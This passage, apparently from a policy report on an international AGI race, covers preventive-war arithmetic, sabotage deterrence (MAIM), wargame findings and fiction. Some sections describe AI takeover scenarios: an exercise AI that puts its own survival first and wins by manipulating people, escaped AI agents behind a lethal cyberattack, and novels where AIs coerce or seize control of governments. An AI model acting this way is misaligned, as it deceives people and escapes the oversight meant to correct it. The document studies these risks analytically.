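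Goldstein and Salib expect a country with AGI to win proxy wars even if deterrence holds, since nuclear powers rarely threaten to use their weapons over someone else's territory. They argue that if China won the race, the United States could still defend itself but could no longer police the world. For example, it probably could not credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

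Fearon agrees that an early lead could help a country seize land that its opponent does not consider vital, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. But he thinks that once several countries have AGI, it will mostly help defenders, because attacking forces have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons make them easier to find and hit. If so, a leader would have to use its advantage early or keep the technology from spreading.

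### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

Katzke and Futerman compare the sudden leap assumed in an AGI race to the arrival of nuclear weapons. But nuclear weapons did not let the United States dominate the Soviet Union, even in the four years when no other country had them. By most estimates, the United States also produced about half of the world's manufactured goods then.

The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe during those years, and in 1946 it rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. In 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The United States supplied the city by air and moved bombers to Britain, but it did not try to force its way through the blockade or openly threaten to use the bomb.

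One explanation is that the monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the country surrender. The Soviet army also threatened Western Europe, which gave Moscow a deterrent before it had a bomb.

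Winter-Levy emphasises political restraint. American leaders did not think the public would accept an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war or appear to be the aggressor. They may also have thought they had more time, because American intelligence considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

A shortage of bombs does not seem to have been the only reason the United States held back. By 1955 it had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons, compared with about 200 for the Soviet Union, and it still did not attack. But by then the Soviet Union could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so we cannot tell from this later restraint whether conscience or fear mattered more.

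A country that outgrew all others would probably have enough weapons, but its strongest rivals would already have nuclear arsenals, unlike the Soviet Union in 1945. Whether it would hold back from attacking is harder to predict, because the restraint of one democracy, the United States, is weak evidence about how another government would act. Moral objections to attacking might also be weaker. Pimpale cites research by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press suggesting that very accurate missiles with small warheads could destroy an arsenal while killing tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions. A leader today would know, as Truman did not, how quickly a monopoly like America's on nuclear weapons can end.

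## How would rivals respond as the gap opens?

The Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly by spying on the bomb project and building a bomb of its own. A country falling behind in AI could do much the same. It could also cut off the leader's supplies, sabotage its data centres, go to war with it, ally with it or try to negotiate. These choices affect one another. A country has little reason to fight if it expects to catch up, for instance, or to negotiate if it cannot trust any agreement.

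### Catching up and stealing

China may not want to stop the United States from building AGI first. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy, in which China lets American companies do the pioneering work, copies the results through espionage and then puts them to better use. Attacking those companies would undermine this strategy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

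Stealing the leader's technology suits a country with more factories and robots than the leader, but it fails if the technology improves faster than spies can copy it. A follower could also catch up by investing more. In the earlier toy example, the other countries can stop Country A's rise by matching its reinvestment rate, but they would have to halve their citizens' consumption overnight.

Theft can make war less likely, because a country that can copy the leader's AI has less reason to attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their work. Better security at American laboratories would slow the spread of AI to rivals, but it might also make an attack more likely.

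### Cutting off supplies

A follower could try to deny the leader the chips, materials and markets that keep its lead growing. To test how well this might work, Sytsma took the simulations in which the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower. He then imposed a package of restrictions from the moment the leader first became five times as rich until year 20.

He compared two packages. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that make it harder for the leader to turn its income into more hardware. "Ecosystem containment" is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, government purchasing rules and lists of trusted suppliers. The table gives the results for the strong version of each.

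| | Hundredfold gap averted | Average delay if not averted |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, with an intelligence explosion | 11.5% | 1.3 years |
| Full-stack denial, without one | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| Ecosystem containment, with an intelligence explosion | 0.8% | 0.1 years |
| Ecosystem containment, without one | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

The 92.8 percent applies only to the hundredfold gaps that arose without an intelligence explosion, about 80 of roughly 2,000. Strong denial averts only about 15 percent of all hundredfold gaps.

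Sytsma's restrictions do poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because they are mild. Strong denial lowers λx, the rate at which a technology lead compounds, by 0.06, while his range for λx goes up to 0.50. If λx starts at 0.30, the lead doubles every 2.9 years instead of every 2.3. A blockade that stopped nearly all new chips from reaching the leader would have a much larger effect, but it would also come much closer to war.

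The test also leaves out how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose these restrictions, and how the leader would respond. The follower would need to control something the leader could not quickly replace, as China does with rare earths, or have allies who did, but Sytsma's model does not include alliances.

Strong denial works better if the follower starts earlier. In an intelligence explosion, it averts about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if the follower acts while the income gap is still small. But about a fifth of the leads in Sytsma's simulations would have closed anyway, so an early response would sometimes start a damaging conflict needlessly. If the follower waits until it can tell whether a lead will close without intervention, it may be too late to respond effectively.

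### The arithmetic of preventive war

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational governments should prefer a settlement that divides what they are disputing roughly as a war would have. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why they sometimes fight anyway. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies two of Fearon's explanations to superintelligence.

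Private information is one obstacle to a deal. Each government knows its own strength better than its rival does and has reasons to exaggerate it, so they may disagree about what is fair. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms run inside it, and the problem gets worse as companies keep their best models to themselves. Delaney notes that a few well-placed spies could reduce the uncertainty.

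The other is the commitment problem, which Delaney considers more important. A country about to become much stronger cannot convincingly promise to be generous later, because by then nobody will be able to hold it to the promise. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war this way even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

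Suppose two countries are competing for a prize worth 1 a year. Each year counts for slightly less than the one before, so the whole prize is worth 10. If they fought today, the follower would have a 40 percent chance of winning all of it. By next year the leader's AI will have cut that chance to 5 percent. A war would reduce each side's payoff by 1.

Fighting now is worth 3 to the follower (0.4 × 10 − 1). Fighting next year would be worth −0.5, so the follower could no longer credibly threaten war, and the leader would have no need to give it anything. The leader can promise large payments in later years, but both governments know it could break the promise. The most it can hand over now is this year's whole prize, which is worth 1. That is less than the 3 the follower expects from fighting, so the follower attacks.

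Both countries would have preferred a deal to war. War is worth 5 to the leader (0.6 × 10 − 1), so a peaceful split of 6 for the leader and 4 for the follower would leave both better off. But the follower would receive most of its share only after it had become too weak to insist on it.

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Value of war now | Most that peace can offer | Does the follower attack? |
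|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| War costs the follower 4 | 0 | 1 | No |
| The follower would win only 15% of wars today | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Its chance falls to 35% next year and stays there | 3 | 3.25 | No |
| The leader can guarantee it a quarter of every later year's prize | 3 | 3.25 | No |

With the other numbers unchanged, any cost above 3 would prevent the war. The losses from a nuclear war would probably far exceed anything a follower could gain by starting one, so China is unlikely to begin a full-scale war over AI. Fearon's later argument about AGI adds another reason for restraint. If nuclear weapons protect a follower from conquest however rich the leader becomes, the follower's position will not collapse as it does in the example, and it has less to fear from waiting.

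The speed of the change matters too. Suppose the follower's chance of winning falls from 40 percent to 5 percent in steps of five points a year. The leader can keep the peace each year by giving the follower a share of that year's prize, starting at 75 percent in the first year and falling to 50 percent in the sixth. After that it can stop giving anything, because the follower is too weak to gain from a war. The follower ends up just as weak as in the original example, but in no year would it have done better by attacking. A country that outgrew its rivals through steady reinvestment might therefore avoid a preventive war that a sudden intelligence explosion might provoke.

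A follower might attack even if it isn't sure it will fall behind. Suppose its chance of winning will either stay at 40 percent or drop to 5 percent, and it will find out which next year. By the same arithmetic, it should attack now if it thinks the drop is more than about 26 percent likely.

How rivals respond depends a great deal on what their governments believe about AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out a framework for judging when AGI might tempt a state to go to war. According to the newsletter Import AI, their answer is that AI makes war more likely if people believe it will be powerful. This makes advising a government awkward, because explaining how much AI could change might help leaders prepare for it but could also give them a reason to attack.

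Mueller points out that a country that already had AGI might also attack to preserve its advantage. In the example, the leader's advantage grows over time, so it should wait. But if diffusion were about to erase its lead, the leader would be the one whose position was weakening, and a follower's promise not to exploit its new strength would be just as hard to believe.

### Threatening sabotage

An attack on an AI project could be much smaller than a war. Mueller's list of targets includes data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models and the people who build them, and an attacker could use anything from hacking to missiles. Some of these methods cost so little that a government might try them even with a poor chance of success. If it expected to stay anonymous, threats of retaliation would do little to deter it.

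In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace, a plan they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each major power would threaten to disable any rival project that seemed close to giving its owner control of the world. It might begin with covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, then physically attack data centres if the project continued. Knowing this, no country would make an open bid for superintelligence.

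Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM against its critics, stress that it differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a country would act before the dangerous system existed, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until governments had better ways to check on one another.

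A country can sabotage a rival's AI project in time only if it knows how far the project has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is a bigger difficulty than the deterrence plan called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) allows for. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also point out that the size and heat of the largest data centres make them hard to hide, and that most AI laboratories have weak security. Their plan includes inspections and chips that report their location.

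The reply is convincing about buildings but less so about research, because a rival could count the chips in a data centre and still not know whether its owner was using them to serve customers or to design the next model.

In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, David Abecassis objects that the plan's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Abecassis worries that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that inspections would let governments agree on earlier limits if necessary.

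They also argue that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But that example relies on retaliation, which they say MAIM does not need. It may also be hard to tell in practice when recursion begins. By METR's estimate, AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, and no obvious moment separates that from research that AI does alone.

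Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early and start a larger conflict. They also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja see the bid for superintelligence as the aggression and sabotage as a form of self-defence. They say rivals will prepare to sabotage one another whatever anyone recommends, so agreeing on a sequence of responses that starts with milder steps would make war less likely.

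Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that victims might struggle to tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who was responsible. They are right if the aim is only to make projects fail, but they also want early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A government that cannot identify the saboteur does not know whose line it crossed or whom to negotiate with. It might also mistake an accident for an attack, since training runs often fail for ordinary reasons.

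Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a country that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage. Suppose a successful project is worth 10 and sabotage works 60 percent of the time. Continuing is then worth 4 on average before costs, and stopping is worth nothing, so the threat deters only if the project costs more than 4. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some countries might continue anyway, but expect them to choose less alarming methods and divert money from research to protection. The race would then continue, but more slowly.

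MAIM seems least suited to use against a country that wins by reinvesting. Rivals could, in principle, recognise a laboratory where AI was designing its own successors as a threat. They would find it much harder to justify bombing the power plants, robot factories and commercial data centres of an economy that was simply growing faster than theirs.

### Making an attack less tempting

Some analysts want to rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to MAIM. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare for any outcome instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. They propose making the US AI industry harder to cripple and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

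Resilience could ease the commitment problem. A follower that expected to survive several years in second place would have less reason to gamble on a war, as in the row of the table where its chance of winning falls only to 35 percent. But rivals may see the same measures as a threat when the leader takes them. MAIM's supporters advise against protecting AI projects too heavily, because rivals could take a data centre that nobody can sabotage as preparation for a bid for dominance. Frelinger and Mueller's advice is therefore safer for a country that is behind than for one that is far ahead.

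The location of data centres raises a similar conflict. MAIM's designers want them far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people. Mueller notes that putting possible targets near civilians can make a threat of retaliation more believable. Doing so might prevent an attack, but it would make any attack far more dangerous.

### Joining the leader

Middle powers, which cannot compete at the frontier alone, have fewer ways to resist. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could slow a superpower by refusing to supply it, though probably only for a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but few governments would believe such a threat over something as hard to define as dangerous AI research.

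Some forecasters therefore expect middle powers to ally with one superpower and hope it wins, a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager". They expect a race to superintelligence to end in one of three ways:

- One country gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.
- People lose control of a powerful AI, which leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.
- A superpower that is falling behind attacks, and a major war follows.

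The wager can succeed only in the first case, and only if the ally has backed the superpower that finishes first. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of avoiding war, an 85 percent chance of keeping control of the AI and a 60 percent chance that the ally's patron finishes first. The patron then has a 41 percent chance of winning without war or loss of control. If there is a 70 percent chance that it treats its allies well afterwards, the wager has a 29 percent chance of succeeding.

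Staying neutral would not protect a country from a world war or an uncontrolled AI, so a country deciding whether to ally with a contender should compare what the winner would give an ally with what it would give a neutral country. The ally faces the commitment problem again, because the winner will no longer need its help after the race.

The forecast is simpler than the evidence so far supports. It assumes that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines which countries prevail, and that once AI has automated most AI research, the country with the best AI will improve fastest, so its lead can only grow. But Chinese companies have stayed within months of American ones with about a ninth of the computing power, and in Sytsma's model, copying can close a lead even when better AI helps its owner improve faster. A country's factories also determine how quickly it can turn designs into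 robots and weapons, and nuclear arsenals may protect a country whose AI is years behind.

The forecasters accept that no single factor would decide the outcome if progress stalled before AI could automate research. Their assumption is best understood as a claim about an intelligence explosion, and it holds only if the explosion lasts long enough for the leader to build something its rivals cannot resist.

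If other factors matter, middle powers have more to bargain with. Davidson's American-led bloc, for example, would lose its narrow majority of world output without Australia. A country in that position could demand a great deal before joining, but it might get very little if it waited until the bloc had grown enough to do without it.

### Sharing the gains as a bargain

In the preventive-war example, the leader could prevent the attack by giving the follower this year's prize and a guaranteed 22 percent of every later one. The leader would keep 7 of the 10, compared with the 5 it could expect from a war, so it would benefit from making a promise it could not break.

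Cash payments would not solve the problem, since the leader could stop them at any time. The leader would do better to hand over something it could not take back, such as a model's weights or help building chip factories on the follower's territory, which would make the follower stronger rather than just richer. In the example, a follower that kept at least a 32 percent chance of winning a war next year would not need any promise about later years. Mueller lists technology-sharing agreements among the ways to reassure a possible attacker.

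This kind of sharing speeds up the diffusion that a country trying to outgrow everyone else would want to prevent. It could also give a dangerous model to a less careful government. A leader that mainly wanted security might still accept the bargain, but one that wanted dominance would probably refuse, and its rivals would learn something about its plans from the refusal.

Rivals could instead agree on limits, but each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military systems are so alike that inspectors would need to see a country's commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring special hardware or watermarks. Companies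 might join to win government contracts or keep access to rich markets.

Miles Brundage, another contributor, suggests penalties for breaking agreed safety standards, including tariffs, financial restrictions and, in extreme cases, the threat of force. He distinguishes this from a pre-emptive strike because the target would know in advance which rules it must not break. Governments that followed the rules could get early access to the benefits of AI.

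The cartel could help limit AI weapons, but it would do little about a growing economic lead. The leader in this scenario invests mainly in civilian chips, power plants and factories, which the cartel's rules would exempt.

### Diplomacy in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May and September 2026, but neither government agreed to slow down. Judging by models of preventive war, an agreement would probably be easiest to reach before either country pulled far ahead, while each could still punish the other for breaking it.

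On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader agreement among governments that people must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

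Disclosure and independent checks could reduce the private-information problem, because governments would have less need to guess what rivals were building. The published outline barely addresses the commitment problem. A country could disclose every incident, keep people in charge of its AI and still grow strong enough to ignore everyone else.

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned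 that limiting it would push companies towards other training methods, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

If both countries limited how capable their models could be, and each could check that the other complied, the follower would have time to reach the same level and would then have less reason to fear a sudden collapse in its position. But the limit would not restrict how many copies of a model a country runs or how many factories it builds. The United States could stay within the limit and still use its larger supply of chips to outgrow China.

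## What happens when people play the race out in games?

In models of war and bargaining, each country has a short list of choices. In a role-playing exercise, people play governments and companies, so they can bluff, bargain, or try something the designers didn't anticipate. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began playing out the AI race this way in 2017.

Most of these games follow a similar pattern. Each team plays a state or a company, and each turn represents several months or years. The team divides a limited budget between making AI more capable, making it safer and other goals, such as military strength. It can also negotiate with other teams. An umpire decides what happens, often by rolling dice when the result is uncertain. A team with excellent hackers might steal a rival's model on a roll of three or more, while a weaker team would need a six. After the last turn, the players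 discuss what they did and why, and some learn what their rivals were planning.

### When the losing state goes to war

Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed the game Intelligence Rising to explore a race of this kind. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2024, published in *Futures* in 2025), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe what its facilitators learned from running it 43 times, for almost 200 hours in total, between September 2020 and July 2024.

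The game usually has four teams, for example the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides which AI research to fund. A chart called a technology tree shows which advances depend on earlier ones. Teams commit to their moves before they see anyone else's, and can keep some secret. The facilitator then works out the results using dice and each team's scores for budget, soft power, hard power and cyber power. The players' briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, says they were invited for their background in developing or regulating AI.

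The companies usually end up racing each other. They talk to governments about safety but often neglect it internally. States reach international agreements, but players sometimes break them. Poor cybersecurity can also change who is ahead.

The most important finding for this scenario is that states that are falling behind often attack the leader late in the game, when it gets close to radically transformative AI (AI that would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did). They attack to stop the leader from deploying it, even when safety work has gone well. Taking every precaution would be enough to prevent disaster in *Racing to the Precipice*, but in these games a leader that does so can still provoke a war by being about to win.

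Players may go to war more readily than real governments would. They know roughly when the session will end, so they have little reason to protect a reputation or fear later retaliation. They also lose nothing when their country is bombed. The finding is therefore better evidence that safety work alone may not reassure a rival than evidence that a real government would attack.

The results also depend on who is playing and whom they represent. In one published game, the player running China had played before and put large resources into secret moves early, while others were still learning the rules. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, said that who holds power in the United States is among the biggest influences on the race, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

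### Which country wants to slow down

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project run an exercise based on AI 2027. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen players. One played the US president, another the president's chief of staff, and a third everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and AI improved as fast as it does in AI 2027.

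Adler played the AI. Dice determined its values, and his roll produced a system that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Unlike Sytsma's model, the exercise allows for an AI with goals of its own.

Another player took part in two versions of the game, in which different governments were worried about AI. In the first, a cautious and competent US government led an international agreement to pause. The set-up resembled Plan A, Kokotajlo's proposal for delaying superintelligence, which he explains on a Lawfare podcast. China accepted the deal because it would probably have lost the race otherwise, and the humans won easily.

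In the second version, China was the cautious and competent government, and it considered both American dominance and an AI takeover unacceptable. It had little to offer a United States that was ahead and did not want to stop. Even Brazil, an economic partner, would not support China's proposal because it feared opposing Washington. The AI systems won easily, mainly by persuading people and exploiting their conflicts.

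This fits the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a leader gives up less than a follower by pausing. It also adds a possibility the model leaves out, that a follower may want a joint pause but have no way to get one. But this evidence comes from one game of each version, and the second began only about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. With several more years, it might have built enough computing power to bargain with.

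In the second game, missile strikes on data centres also destroyed much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. For example, if Taiwan's monthly chip production equals 3 percent of the world's computing power before an attack, and the attack destroys 70 percent of that power, a month's production equals 10 percent of what is left. A country planning to sabotage its rival would therefore need to consider who controls the supply of replacement chips, which the simpler models of sabotage leave out.

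At one point in the same game, one company's AI systems made up slightly more than half of all the AI in the world, up from about 20 percent. This resembles the concentration of power in the one-country scenario, but it is weak evidence of how likely that scenario is, because the designers chose how unevenly to distribute computing power at the start.

The exercise could also make a takeover look too hard or too easy, depending on the AI player's skill. Adler pointed out that a real superintelligence would make better plans than he could. But the player who tried both versions doubted that real AI would be as persuasive as the AI in the games.

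Kokotajlo's team held more than 25 tabletop exercises while preparing AI 2027, and the current exercise uses that scenario's timetable. A game that ends much as the scenario does is therefore not independent evidence for it.

### One government in the dark

In RAND's "Day After" exercises, 10 to 16 people all play on the same side, as senior US officials advising the president during an AI crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Each session lasts two hours, has only two turns and requires no preparation. Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. RAND has since run hundreds, according to *"Day After" AGI Games*.

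*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of "Two Moonshots", the game closest to a race. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party plans to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, an American company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for help.

The players disagreed about whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would were willing to bypass normal government procedures and act more aggressively. Players' views on this also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were more willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

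The players had the same reports, but the scenario did not tell them how large the advantage was. Their recommendations depended on what they believed about its size, which economists and security analysts have not settled either. This supports Karl Mueller's argument that governments could start a war over an advantage that does not exist.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another scenario, "Robot Insurgency", in which a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If an AI had escaped human control, they wanted China's help to stop it from spreading. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. In the second turn, players learn that escaped AI agents carried out the attack, so a government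 that had mobilised against China would have antagonised the country whose help it now needed.

The four runs of this scenario had 50 players in total, of whom 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and only seven were current or former senior government decision-makers. RAND invited people partly for their experience with AI or national security, and some on the recommendation of other guests. The mix also varied greatly between runs, from 12 analysts among 14 players in the first to no analysts in the last.

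China appears in these exercises only through what the Americans are told about it. The exercises can show how a US government might misread China, but not how Chinese officials would interpret the American response. Running the same crisis separately with a Chinese team, then exchanging the two teams' decisions, would show more about how a conflict could escalate.

Two other sets of exercises involved different governments and dangers, but neither was about who wins a race to AGI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises about AI-designed viruses, with 119 participants.

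### A danger shared by every player

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge modified Civilization V, a commercial computer game in which each player leads a civilisation from ancient times to the near future. CSER added superintelligence, which gives the player who discovers it mastery of science. But if players spend too little on safety research, a rogue superintelligence can emerge and destroy humanity.

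All players share one measure of risk. Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod* explains that every AI research centre on the map adds to it, and everyone loses if it reaches 800. This means a player can lose because of other countries' research centres. Military AI gives a player an advantage in war but also increases the risk. Safety research protects rivals as well as the player who does it, so each player has a reason to leave it to others.

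Shahar Avin, who managed the project, told MIT Technology Review that the team wanted to test its own understanding of the risks and see how players would respond. The game was also meant to reach the public. A critic quoted in *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* objected that players might give the game's messages too much weight because it carried Cambridge's name. The criticism is fair, since the 800-point limit is a rule that makes the game work and doesn't estimate how much research the world can survive.

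Civilization models a country reinvesting its gains more closely than the other games do. Players use what their cities produce to build things that raise later production, so an early lead can compound over many turns, whereas a two-hour exercise about one crisis is too short for anyone to build an economy. But Civilization's designers chose its growth rates to make the game entertaining, so we cannot use its results to estimate how quickly a real country would outgrow its rivals.

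### Why the results are not probabilities

Games are useful for finding options that a model's designer left out and for seeing how people misunderstand one another. One game is enough to show that a strategy is worth considering, but estimating how often something would happen requires many more.

An outcome that never occurs in a set of games could still occur in reality, even if every game were an independent and perfectly realistic test. The table shows how common it could be, at the 95 percent confidence level.

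| Number of games | Example | Highest plausible frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Robot Insurgency | 53% |
| 6 | Two Moonshots | 39% |
| 17 | Documented games of Intelligence Rising | 16% |
| 43 | All games of Intelligence Rising in the study | 7% |

So if no team in six runs had recommended attacking China, more than a third of similar teams might still do so.

The larger problem is that the designers decide much of what winning means, and running more games would not solve it. If the rules give control of the world to the first country that builds AGI, a follower that wants to survive has to stop that country. A war in that game shows how players respond to the rule, but it is not evidence that AGI would bring such power. If the rules let followers copy the technology after a few turns, the same players might wait instead.

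Players also come mostly from professions and networks that already take AI seriously, and they may not behave like the leaders they portray. Umpires make many quick decisions that affect the result. One player in the AI Futures exercise wished that the game's responses to creative strategies depended less on these decisions.

The published findings rely heavily on the people who run the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues documented only 17 of their 43 games and based their conclusions on structured interviews with three senior facilitators. Facilitators see many games and can notice patterns that a single player would miss, but they may remember a dramatic war more easily than an uneventful agreement.

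They may also want the game to teach a particular lesson. Intelligence Rising is meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk and to explore possible futures, and Gruetzemacher told Axios he hoped that playing it would convince the Trump administration that AI development needs coordination. The game may teach that well, but a test of whether coordination is necessary would have to allow for the possibility that it isn't.

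### What a better test would record

Researchers could learn more by changing one rule at a time. For example, they could randomly assign groups to play with or without inspections of each other's data centres, and decide before the first game what would count as a war. If inspections reduced the share of games ending in war from 50 to 25 percent, researchers would need about 58 games of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At Intelligence Rising's usual length, those games would take more than 500 hours in total. Detecting a fall from 75 to 25 percent with the same probability would take only about 15 games of each kind.

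Designers should vary the size of the winner's advantage between games. If followers attack only when the first country to build AGI would gain permanent control, the results support a narrower conclusion than if they also attack when its lead would last a year. Hiding the number of turns from players would help show whether wars happen late because a rival is about to win or because the session is about to end.

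Before each turn, players could privately write down how far ahead they think each rival is, what they expect it to do and how likely it is to attack. Comparing these answers with the rivals' actual positions and plans would measure misunderstandings directly, instead of relying on players' memories in the debrief. Researchers should also record every move and every decision by the umpire, including the odds behind each dice roll. A second umpire could independently judge some of the same moves to show how much the rulings depend on one person's opinion.

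Language models could make it affordable to run large numbers of games. To study a war between the United States and China, Heritage Foundation (2026) first used AI simulations to suggest hypotheses, then an exercise with 15 people to examine the reasoning behind decisions, and then more AI simulations to test the resulting model at scale. This approach could help identify which rules are worth testing with human players. But running a thousand games with the same language model is more like asking one person a thousand times than asking a thousand people, and nobody knows how closely that model's choices would match a president's.

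A game that tests the scenario in which one country wins by reinvesting would also need an economy that grows over many turns. Each team would choose how much to consume, reinvest and share, and the leader's advantage would gradually shrink as rivals copied it. Researchers could then record each country's share of world output and its rivals' estimates of that share, and see whether the rivals responded while they could still catch up.

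## How has fiction told the story, and where does it part from the analysis?

Unlike a two-hour game, a novel can show an economy growing for as many years as the plot needs, but the novels closest to this scenario leave out either the winning country or that growth.

In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), an American superpower gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles, and the computer soon detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian. The two governments let the machines communicate, then become alarmed and cut the link. The machines fire missiles until the governments restore it, then join forces and rule both countries, offering peace in return for obedience. Neither superpower has outgrown the other, and Colossus needs no factories because people have already given it weapons. The plot anticipates Katzke and Futerman's warning that a system able to defeat a rival's army could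 also defeat the state that built it.

The fictional prelude to *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark's non-fiction book about the future of AI, is much closer to reinvestment. A secret team inside a large company, the Omegas, builds an AI called Prometheus that excels at designing better AI. They set it to work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and spend the earnings on renting more computers. Their money nearly doubles every eight hours until they run short of tasks. Prometheus then makes films, and later designs products that the Omegas sell through companies that hide where the ideas came from. The profits pay for news channels, which help politicians the Omegas favour to win elections. Eventually, the team runs the world through an alliance of governments.

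Doubling every eight hours would turn $1,000 into $1 million in just over three days. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the fastest doubling of a whole economy at about 1.2 years, roughly 1,300 times as long. The Omegas can grow so quickly at first because they rent computers that others have already built. They also have no rivals, since nobody outside knows that Prometheus exists. A country could not hide thousands of new power plants and factories.

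Elliot Ackerman and James Stavridis, a retired US admiral, return to rivalry between states in *2054* (2024). Twenty years after a war between the United States and China, an American president collapses during a speech and dies, apparently killed remotely using a breakthrough in AI. Old and new powers, companies and spies hunt for the science behind it while the United States slides towards civil war. They compete for a secret, so reinvestment has little to do with who gets ahead. The novel is more useful on domestic politics, because it shows a country trying to compete abroad while its citizens no longer trust their government.

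### Forecasts told as stories

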